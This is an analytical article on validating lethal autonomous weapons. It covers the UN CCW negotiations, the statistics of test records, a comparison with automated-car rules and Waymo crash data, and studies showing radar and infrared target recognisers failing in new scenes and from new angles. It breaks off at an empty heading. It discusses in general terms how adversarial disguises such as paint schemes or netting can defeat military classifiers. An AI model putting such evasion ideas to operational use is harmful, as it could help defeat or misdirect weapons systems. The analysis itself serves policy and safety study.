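# Validating lethal autonomous weapons: failures of generalisation, robustness and interpretability, and the search for international standards

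## What it means to validate an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Once a person activates it, its sensors and software determine what it strikes, and that person may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Validation is the gathering of evidence that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Machine learning makes validation harder because the software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. States have not agreed on a standard for how much evidence is enough.

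Diplomats deal with these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 their Seventh Review Conference gave the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two years to develop an instrument on LAWS, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the parties left open whether it will be legally binding. Meanwhile, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to LAWS. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges the protocol's parties to carry out a weapons review, a state's own legal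 check of each new weapon. These duties mean little unless somebody knows how the weapon will behave, and that knowledge has to come from validation.

### Which weapons count

The GGE spent three years describing the weapons under discussion. Delegates call the description a "characterisation" because they did not want to fix a legal definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December draft, covered any "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks, the chair's team had restored "identify" alongside "select and engage". Identification is probably the most important of the three functions for a validator, because it is the one engineers now hand to machine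 learning.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

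The characterisation was among the passages that changed in that week's debate, which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) covers. The chair proposed the plainer "operate together" in place of "functionally integrated", and his new sentence omitted the word "can". Britain and Ireland wanted "can" restored. Ireland worried that "operate together to" identify a target could read as a statement about what the designers intended. China instead asked for a text limited to systems whose designers meant them primarily to kill people. The chair declined, citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which also proved very effective against tanks.

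The adopted characterisation depends on what a system is capable of, not on the purpose of its design or its primary function. A few hours before the adoption, the chair put this on record as the group's understanding, explaining that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation. The United Nations transcript of his remarks is the output of speech-recognition software and has no official standing.

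He also explained an exception missing from the December draft, which clarified only that a weapon remains a LAWS when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The September text excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out have determined the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation. A drone that its crew sends against a tank column they have already found is therefore outside the characterisation, but the same drone sent to look for tanks in a valley is inside it, because the software then determines which objects are tanks. Ireland had called the exception a possible loophole, arguing that an operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer the weapon stays in the air.

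This characterisation does not depend on artificial intelligence, and it includes some quite old weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the Israeli Harpy as an early case. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into. It entered service in the late 1980s to attack radars. It behaves predictably because its tracking function is simple. An engineer can specify the properties of the radio signal that triggers it, then test in a laboratory whether the receiver responds only to that signal.

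AI-enabled LAWS depend on a machine-learned model to recognise or choose their targets. Nobody wrote down for the model what a tank looks like. Engineers gave it thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusted its internal numbers until the outputs matched the labels. It may have picked up the outline of the turret. It may also have picked up the churned mud that tends to surround tanks in photographs. (Plenty of military drones, with or without clever software, are not LAWS at all, because a pilot on the ground chooses the target.)

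### A tank and a tractor

Suppose an army orders a drone that must tell a tank from a tractor. The contract requires the software to classify 98% of tanks and 98% of tractors correctly, in daylight, from a height of 500 metres. Verification means checking that the software meets this specification. It scores 98% on both in the agreed set of pictures, so the drone passes.

Now the army takes the drone to a farming district with forty tractors for every tank. For every 41 vehicles, the drone will on average correctly mark 0.98 tanks and wrongly mark 0.8 tractors (2% of forty), so about 45% of the vehicles it marks as tanks are tractors. The builders met the contract's requirements, but the army cannot decently use the weapon. Validation would have caught this because it checks the weapon against what the army needs in that district. Test and evaluation (T&E) supplies the evidence for both checks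 through flight trials, simulations and analysis of their results.

The army needs the drone to stay within the law, which even a perfect classifier can only partly ensure. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a tractor is a civilian object until somebody uses it to tow a gun, and it can become one again when the towing stops. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to its ordinary passengers. The bus may well look the same to a camera in both cases. The ICRC asked states to limit LAWS to objectives that are military by nature, a restriction that was in earlier drafts but not in the July 2026 draft. Without it, a validator who has tested how well the drone recognises tanks and tractors still needs a way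 to test how well it recognises lawful targets, which no collection of labelled photographs can provide.

Any validation result also holds only for a stated range of terrain, weather, sensors, targets and threats, which engineers call the operating envelope. A claim that a weapon works is incomplete unless it specifies that envelope.

### What a good score leaves open

Generalisation is how well a model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. It tends to suffer under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested the model and those in which it is used. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe "brittleness", an often rapid decline in performance outside the training data, sometimes over variations that a human would expect to be irrelevant. In their example, developers train a model on many landscapes but then repeatedly tune it against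 trials in temperate Europe. The model may end up performing badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Conditions also change over time. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, mention an army changing its uniforms halfway through a war. Validators therefore have to ask whether a good test score will hold in other places and at later times.

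Robustness is how well a model's performance holds under disturbance of any kind, natural or deliberate. An adversarial input is an object, pattern or signal that someone has designed to make the model err. Unlike a natural disturbance such as fog, it can target the model's particular weaknesses. A model that errs on one paint scheme in ten thousand has excellent average performance, but an enemy who discovers that scheme can use it on every vehicle. Validators therefore cannot judge from the average how bad the worst case is, or how easily an opponent could find it.

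Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out why a model gave a particular output. The design of the Harpy's receiver explains its output. In a neural network, the reason is spread across millions of numbers, and a validator who cannot extract it does not know whether the drone recognised a tank by its turret or by the mud, or whether it will still recognise tanks when the scene changes. Operators who can see only the output also find it hard to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

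Colijn and Podar conclude from this opacity that it is impossible to control or measure what we do not understand. This seems too strong. Their white paper argues from general kinds of AI failure and offers no trial data from weapons. Testers can also measure how often a system fails without understanding how it works.

### What a clean test record proves

Let p be the unknown probability that the drone fails in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time, which means solving

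(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the drone's failure rate is about 0.1%. The 95% means that a drone that really did fail once in 1,000 attempts would still complete 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the army would need some 4,700 trials, with only that one failure, to get back to 0.1%. If the engineers respond to the failure by retraining the model, they have a different model, and strictly speaking they have to start the trials again.

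The sample size n must count only the trials in which the error could occur. If the worry is that the drone will attack tractors, those are the trials with a tractor in view. An army that flies 3,000 sorties without an error but meets tractors on only 100 of them has bounded the rate of attacks on tractors at about 3% per encounter, thirty times the 0.1% bound for errors across all sorties.

All of this rests on two words, "independent" and "representative", and a test report can easily take both for granted.

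Trials are not independent when they share conditions that affect the result. Suppose the 3,000 trials are video frames, 300 from each of ten flights. The light, dust, camera and vehicles hardly change within a flight, so if the model gets one frame right, it will probably get the others right. In the extreme case where all the frames from a flight succeed or fail together, the army has effectively run only ten trials. If none of the ten fails, the upper bound on the failure rate p is about 26% (the 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it is accurate only for small p).

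Representativeness is the harder condition, because the trials have to come from the same mix of situations as the later use. Colijn and Podar describe the usual practice in machine learning, which is to split one collection of data at random into training and test data. A random split makes the test data representative only of that collection. If the army took all its pictures in summer, the test pictures will all show summer too.

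Suppose 5% of real engagements happen in conditions the trials never included, such as snow or a new kind of camouflage. The trials provide no evidence about those engagements, and in the worst case the drone fails in all of them. The bound on the overall failure rate is then 95% of 0.1% plus 5%, or roughly 5.1%. Running thirty thousand or even three million trials in the same conditions would barely lower it, because none would cover the missing 5%. The remedies are to test in the missing conditions or to keep the drone out of them. The GGE's December draft includes a request that states test with realistic simulations of operational environments, which amounts to a request for representative trials but gives no number.

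### Weaker validation, harsher use

The claim to examine is that militaries validate their AI less thoroughly than civilian industries do, and that combat amplifies whatever failures the validation missed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a similar argument: modern AI is harder to validate in peacetime than conventional weaponry, and without additional validation it is more likely to underperform in conflict.

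The arithmetic above already contains a plausible mechanism for the second half. In most civilian settings, developers can estimate the share of unfamiliar situations and reduce it over time. In war, the enemy can increase that share and has every reason to do so. Failures also stop being independent, because if a thousand drones carry the same model, a disguise that works against one of them will very likely work against the rest. The mechanism alone doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice.

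The first half is a claim about institutions, and it is hard to show. Armies keep many of their test results secret, so a missing public record does not prove that nobody ran the tests. Civilian practice does not automatically meet the two conditions of the 3/n rule. The comparison therefore needs a specific industry that uses machine-learned recognition in machines that can kill people and is accountable to someone for the evidence.

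## Automated cars: what civilian validation requires and weapons lack

Automated driving is such an industry. A driverless taxi relies on learned recognition to tell a child from a litter bin, and a mistake can kill people inside or outside the car. In the United States, the taxi's operator must report its crashes to a public authority. Since June 2026, the industry has also had global rules on validation.

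The rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the forum adopted them on 24 June with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada.

There are two texts because vehicle regulators work under two treaties. A law firm's guide, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), explains the difference. A UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement binds the countries that apply it, among them Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, and they recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 Agreement, whose parties include the United States, China and Canada, is a template that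 each country may turn into domestic law. A country that decides it cannot do so has to notify the forum of the cause in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). (NHTSA is the American road-safety regulator.)

As of 4 December 2026, the binding text is still a draft and not yet in force. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month, but the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gives the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the text will take effect as UN Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027. The template has been final since June, when the 1998 treaty's executive committee established it, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) in GlobalAutoRegs' online index of the forum's papers.

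### What a carmaker has to show

The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, whether or not a person sits ready to take over. Car engineers call those conditions the operational design domain, which is another name for the operating envelope. The January draft requires a manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other expected traffic, according to another law firm's account, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

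The company also has to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and making sure somebody deals with them, from early design until the last car leaves the road. Independent auditors inspect the system at intervals, examining the company as well as its product. This matters for software that changes often, because a retrained model has not itself been through trials. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a similar system for the way companies collect data, train models and control changes, partly so that updated models would not need a new approval, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs. That would be convenient, but it would mean relying on the company's procedures instead of direct evidence from new trials of the car.

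Testing takes place in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. A simulator can produce thousands of near-collisions that would be too dangerous to stage with real people, but it contains only what its programmers put in. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the simulator is credible, and regulators may ask for demonstrations or more tests. Inside Global Tech notes that regulators also audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The manufacturer thus has to argue to an auditor that its trials are representative, which the 3/n rule simply assumes.

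The results go into a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at night. The argument could be that it detects them from further away than its braking distance, and the evidence would be measurements of both distances. A reviewer can challenge any of these steps, which is hard to do when given only an accuracy score.

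The rules hold automated cars to the standard of a competent and careful human driver but do not express it as a number. Sidley quotes requirements for an automated driving system (ADS) such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the human comparison and does not presume that any one approach is better, so two companies could pass using quite different measures.

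Under the binding regulation, a national type-approval authority reviews the safety case. European Union law on fully automated vehicles similarly requires approval authorities or their technical services to assess the technical specifications. Under the template, a country can designate its own assessor. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the United States would have to change its practice to get the same outside check.

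Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer has to monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car carries a data recorder for this purpose.

Regulators have already found gaps in the texts. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no provision for assessing them. Japan then raised end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. It was concerned that investigators would have little insight into how such a model decides, and would struggle to reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the forum to discuss whether these systems need their own requirements.

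### One operator's crash record

The United States has no federal safety rule in force for automated driving, but an NHTSA order requires operators to report crashes. According to the robotaxi company Waymo, the order covers every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, as well as many minor ones. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

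| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The top row amounts to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on some judgement. The human benchmark comes from police records, which Waymo adjusts upward for injury crashes by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human injury-crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, still nearly four times Waymo's. The count of serious crashes may rise, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

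Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169.

Outsiders can check part of this record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, estimated that 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough to be police-reportable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* attributes 89 of these to Waymo, 50 to Cruise and 10 to Zoox. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because only Waymo's mileage was available. Cruise's 50 crashes could have come from a safe fleet or a dangerous one, depending on how far its cars had driven.

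Even a large mileage record can be too small to support conclusions once it is divided by city. Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their rate of such crashes is 3/8.6, or about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22 there. The Atlanta record alone therefore cannot show that the cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. In Los Angeles, the cars drove 67.1 million miles without one, which puts the upper bound at about 0.04, low enough against a benchmark of 0.15 to show that they do.

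Much of the evidence has to come after launch. By the same arithmetic, a company needs about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to get the upper bound down to the overall human rate of 0.21, and it will normally revise its software long before it has driven that far. Waymo therefore calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and evaluates the cars' readiness separately, through its safety case.

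### The same requirements applied to a weapon

An army could write down an operating domain for the drone that looks for tanks, such as farmland in summer, in daylight, from 500 metres up. Handling conditions outside that domain is harder. The car rules require a safe fallback, so a taxi that runs into a snowstorm can pull over and wait. A drone can also hold its fire, but only if a person or a system notices that conditions have changed. Operators often find this hard to tell, according to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 paper on the ethics of developing such weapons. Holding fire is also not always safe, because a weapon that protects a ship from missiles fails disastrously if it stops at the wrong moment.

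Armed forces have a fairly close equivalent to civilian safety management. They have long used procedures, including military airworthiness standards, to prevent aircraft crashes and accidental explosions. Those procedures were not written to address a learned model's mistakes, such as misidentifying a tractor, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that current certification offers little clarity on measures or standards specific to AI.

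Realistic testing is harder for weapons than for cars. The Pentagon's former Joint AI Center proposed a sequence that can look more thorough on paper than the car rules: test the algorithm alone, then the algorithm with its human operator, then the integrated system, and finally the whole system with real users in real scenarios. A taxi company can put a safety driver in the car and test it on the streets where it will later work, but an army's exercise uses its own soldiers to play the enemy, usually on its own range, and nobody is trying to kill them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that policymakers who lack better evidence may seek out conflicts in which to test their weapons.

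Unarmed flights could fill part of the gap. The drone could patrol a farming district in peacetime without a warhead and log every vehicle it would have attacked. A crew on the ground could then check what each vehicle was, giving the army a real error rate for tractors in that district. The flights would not provide an error rate for enemy tanks under netting, because there would be none in the district.

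A safety case for the drone would need a human benchmark like the one for cars, which rests on police records of crashes by human drivers and estimates of how far people drive. There is no comparable public record of how many vehicles soldiers assess and how many of those they misidentify. Without one, it is very hard to test whether the drone misidentifies vehicles more or less often than the crew it replaces.

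Weapons assessment also lacks the independence of car approval. A type-approval authority does not sell the cars it approves, whereas a defence ministry typically sets the requirement for a weapon, pays for it, accepts it and uses it in war. Even a tester outside the procurement office works for the government that wants the weapon.

The two fields probably differ most in how systems are monitored in service. A loitering munition destroys its recorder when it hits the target, so it has to send any data over a radio link that the enemy may be jamming. Police can inspect the vehicles and interview witnesses after a car crash, but it may be impossible to find out whether a vehicle burnt in a strike behind enemy lines was a lawful target. Journalists may still learn that a drone hit a bus, but they can't calculate a failure rate, because only the army would have the number of attacks in which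 the drone chose correctly, if anyone counted. Insurers had the same problem with Cruise, because they had a count of failures but not the mileage.

Carmakers can also learn from near-crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The nearest equivalent for a weapon would be a log of attacks that an operator or a software limit stopped in time, which an army could keep without publishing.

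### Law, secrecy and rivalry

Part of the gap is a legal choice. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The legislators explained in the recitals that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That leaves validation to IHL and weapons reviews, which set duties but don't specify how much evidence is needed to meet them.

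Article 2(2) of the EU AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law, applying only a few of the Act's provisions to them. Cars face validation rules because vehicle regulators wrote them, so deleting the Act's military exclusion would not by itself give Europe an equivalent regulator for weapons.

Militaries have a security reason to keep test results secret. If a company reports that its automated taxi brakes late in fog, other engineers can learn from it and hardly anyone can exploit it, but an enemy who learns that a drone misses tanks under a certain kind of netting can use that netting. The United States handles this tension in its weapons reviews by disclosing the process but not the reviews of particular weapons, and *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends that states treat their testing of AI similarly. Outsiders would then see roughly what an auditor sees of a safety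 management system, but not the safety case.

A government that fears falling behind its rivals may also field a weapon before it has finished testing it. The same paper explains this through the security dilemma, in which one state's weapons make others feel less safe and push them to arm. AI makes the dilemma worse because its effect is in the software, which rivals cannot observe the way they can count tanks, and because a faster weapon may seem decisive. The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it by reasoning and does not document a state that skipped a test for this reason. Carmakers compete too, but an authority can keep an unready car off the market, and no authority has similar power over rival states.

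Weapons are harder to validate than cars partly because they face an opponent, which no reform can change. Waymo's figures for June are decent evidence about July because pedestrians in Phoenix do not study the software and change their appearance to defeat it. An enemy does, and once a disguise succeeds, the previous month's data no longer reflect current conditions. Even if an army adopted the whole system for validating cars, including its recorders and auditors, its evidence would go out of date faster.

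### Is military validation really weaker?

How hard institutions try to validate military AI has not been established, and the lack of a binding standard does not settle the question. The car industry also had no global standard until this year, by which time Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

Comparing weapons with cars also makes civilian validation look stricter than it often is. In most countries a company can sell software that ranks job applicants without any public authority testing it first. Even for automated driving, the United States relies heavily on voluntary measures. Companies can choose whether to submit a safety self-assessment, as National Law Review notes. NHTSA is revising its guidance, which is also voluntary, and will take comments until at least July 2027. The new global rules contain no pass mark, and *First UN Global Regulations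 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

Some armed forces have independent testers, which much of civilian industry lacks. The Pentagon's operational test office, for example, is separate from the offices that buy the weapons. Software that ranks applicants rarely has to pass such independent testing. It would be wrong to call these military testers less rigorous than the average software company, and no public data exist to compare them with the best carmakers.

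Weapons increasingly contain AI components from private companies, which makes it hard to assemble the data needed to test every part. Britain's vehicle regulators foresee a similar problem if a supplier gets a driving system approved separately from the car, because one company may withhold information from another and legal responsibility may become unclear.

The claim does hold for the evidence that testing can produce. Waymo's record includes the number of failures, the amount of exposure, a human benchmark and reports that outsiders can partly check. The public record has nothing comparable for AI-enabled LAWS. States could fix some of this by counting engagements as well as errors, recording near misses, and showing this data to an assessor with a security clearance. They could also follow the 2023 paper's advice to certify a weapon for a few tasks first and add others as evidence accumulates.

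Armies cannot accumulate the equivalent of millions of miles of ordinary use in peacetime. One day of a taxi's work is a fair sample of the next, but an army has to predict from exercises how its weapon will behave in a future war, against people who will try to make the prediction wrong. An equally diligent army would therefore still know less about its weapon than a robotaxi company knows about its cars.

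## Target recognition that fails in new conditions

A target recogniser can fail even when no enemy is trying to deceive it. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental program that performed poorly when the sensor and viewpoint changed. Defense One originally reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included in its news digest that month.

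The Air Force first tested the program with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, and the program did well. The Air Force then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost straight above. This time, Simpson said, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried by its stated confidence, which was 90%. He said this happened because the Air Force had supplied the wrong training data.

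Simpson did not give the program's accuracy in the first test, and the 90% is easily mistaken for it. He also didn't say how many trials there were or what counted as a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from his account how much each of them mattered. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test with a second sensor. The case illustrates the problem well, but the 25% can't be used to estimate how often such programs fail in general, which takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

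### What a model learns from its pictures

If tanks are the only vehicles standing in mud in an army's pictures, a model can learn to recognise them by the mud. It will score as well as a model that recognises the turret, even on test pictures from the same collection. The difference appears only when conditions change, for example when a tractor drives into mud and the first model labels it a tank. Researchers call a feature like the mud a shortcut. Training does not discourage shortcuts, because it rewards any feature that separates the labels.

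A change in viewing angle can make recognition fail even when the model has not learned a shortcut. A model may sensibly learn to identify a missile launcher by the row of wheels along its side, but those wheels are not visible from overhead.

The stated confidence fails too, because of how classifiers usually compute it. The model gives each class a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With only two classes, tank and tractor, the confidence that an object is a tank is

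1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the tank score minus the tractor score. If d is 3, the confidence is about 95%. A fallen tree might score low on both classes, but if its tank score is still 3 higher, the model will be 95% confident that the tree is a tank. The formula compares the two classes with each other and has no place for "neither".

Engineers can calibrate a program's confidence scores, adjusting them so that answers with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. They can only do this with the pictures they have, so the calibration may hold no better in new conditions than the accuracy does. Simpson did not explain how the Air Force program calculated its confidence. But if 90% was typical, a rule to ignore answers below 80% would have let most of the wrong ones through.

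### Recognising the field instead of the tank

Radar researchers have known about shortcuts for over twenty years from a collection of images called MSTAR, which the US Air Force's research laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. It contains synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles, including tanks, a bulldozer and a truck. A computer builds each image from radar echoes gathered along an aircraft's flight path. In the standard test, a model trains on images taken from 17° above the horizontal and is tested on images from 15°, which is almost the same view. Neural networks score about 99%. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes harder "extended" tests, which change the angle further, use other versions of a vehicle or move its parts.

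In 2004 and 2005 Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting the ground around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test images. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) listed this among MSTAR's major flaws, since a recogniser could score highly even with the target absent. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues measured how much the ground contributes to a network's output and concluded that networks overfit to it.

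In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) repeated the test with a modern network. He blanked out the middle of each image, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide border of ground, and the network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Shaya trained the network on the blanked images, so his result shows that a network can identify the vehicle from the ground, but not that a network given the whole image relies on the ground. An earlier experiment he cites is better evidence of such reliance. Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the test images of an already trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). The drop may somewhat overstate the reliance, since images with blank surroundings are unfamiliar to the classifier.

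### Equal scores, unequal failures

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, set out to replace MSTAR. Working at China's National University of Defense Technology, they had a drone-mounted radar photograph 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. In the matched test, training and test images came at random from all five. In the scene-change test, models trained on sandstone and bare soil and then had to recognise vehicles in a city, a factory and woodland. These are the results for four of the ten models:

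| Model | Matched conditions | New scenes, overall | Woodland only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% | 2.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% | 27.6% |
| VGG16 | 88.8% | 21.6% | 6.8% |

HDANet's and VGG16's scores differ by 0.3 points in matched conditions and by more than 20 points in woodland. The three models that did best in new scenes had ranked fifth, seventh and ninth of the ten in matched conditions, so the matched score was also a poor guide to which model to buy. Liu and colleagues attribute HDANet's better results across scenes to a second training task, separating the vehicle from its surroundings.

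The change of scenery accounts for only part of the fall between the first two columns, because the models in the scene-change test also had fewer than a third as many training images. Shaya's experiments on the same collection avoid this problem by using the same training in both cases. His network scored 96.8% on new images from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new scenes.

He then trained another network on images that showed only a square around each vehicle. It reached 30.8% accuracy in new scenes, which was better than the first network and suggests that the background had been misleading that one. But the second network scored 94.7% in familiar scenes, so most of the fall in accuracy remained. Part of the reason may be that the squares still showed a good deal of ground, since they were 80 pixels wide and the median vehicle's box was only 45. The vehicle's own image also changes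 with its surroundings. Liu and colleagues found that nearby trees add their echoes to those of a vehicle in woodland, and that a building's radar shadow can hide part of a vehicle. Removing shortcuts would help, but on this evidence it would fall far short of solving the problem.

SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better than ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs. After training on these vehicles, both scored 99.1% on MSTAR in Shaya's tests. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X still scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%, so SARATR-X classified more images correctly from the ground alone. A buyer could not tell this from the 99.1% scores.

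### A different angle

The viewpoint, one of the three things that changed in Simpson's case, can be tested separately. Shaya trained networks on views from one or more of four angles (15°, 30°, 45° and 60° above the horizontal), always with the same number of images, and tested them at the angles he had left out. When the nearest training angle was 15° away, the networks identified 57% of vehicles correctly on average. At 30° away they managed 39%, and at 45° away 26%. Networks that had trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on fresh images from that angle. (The 26% resembles Simpson's 25%, but the tasks and sensors are too different for this to mean anything.)

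Real reference collections are usually uneven, with some vehicles photographed from every side and others from only one. Shaya imitated this by giving the network images of thirty vehicle types from both 15° and 60°, but images of the other ten only from 15°. He rotated the types so that each took a turn among the ten. At 60°, the network recognised the types it had only from 15° 9.0% of the time, which was worse than the 22.4% it achieved when it had no images of any vehicle from 60°.

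The network assigned 89.5% of the neglected vehicles' images to one of the thirty well-covered types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the network using the steep view itself as a clue, so that it labels anything seen from 60° as one of the vehicles it was trained on at that angle. He calls the errors confident, but his experiment recorded only which labels the network chose, not its confidence in them.

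The direction of these errors matters a great deal for a weapon. An army may well have more overhead pictures of enemy tanks than of local tractors. If the effect carries over from radar to cameras, the drone would tend to label tractors as tanks when it looked straight down. It would also recognise tanks well from that angle, so a test that used only tanks would not reveal the problem.

### Infrared cameras in new places

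Infrared cameras are attractive for weapons because they detect heat and so work at night. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well a vehicle detector works on infrared footage from a new source. They trained the detector on three collections of drone images, taken mostly from 40 to 120 metres up. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as the detector finds more of the vehicles, makes fewer false detections and draws more accurate boxes.

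The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the three collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with similar views, and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

Some collections are harder than others, so subtracting these scores from 63.3 is a poor way to measure the effect of the shift. Eker and colleagues also trained detectors with real infrared images from the new collections added, and those scored 67.5 and 52.3. By that comparison, unfamiliarity lowered scores by about 17 points on the similar collection and 27 on the low-altitude one. Simple subtraction would have given 12.5 and 37.7, understating the first drop and overstating the second.

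False alarms can increase even more sharply. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared detectors that look for small drones in infrared video, which matters for air defence. On one video collection, the share of detections that were false rose from 3% to 76% when the detector had been trained on other collections instead of that one. Detectors also lost their targets abruptly when the camera readjusted its contrast.

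Target recognition can transfer well from one set of conditions to another but poorly in reverse. In the same comparison, training on the LRDDv3 collection gave fairly good results on two others, but detectors trained on the greyscale collections hardly worked on LRDDv3. Shaya found a milder asymmetry with radar, where recognition transferred better from 60° to 45° than from 45° to 60°. So even if a drone trained in forests has worked in the desert, an army cannot assume that one developed in the desert will work in a forest.

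### Correcting a test score for the conditions of war

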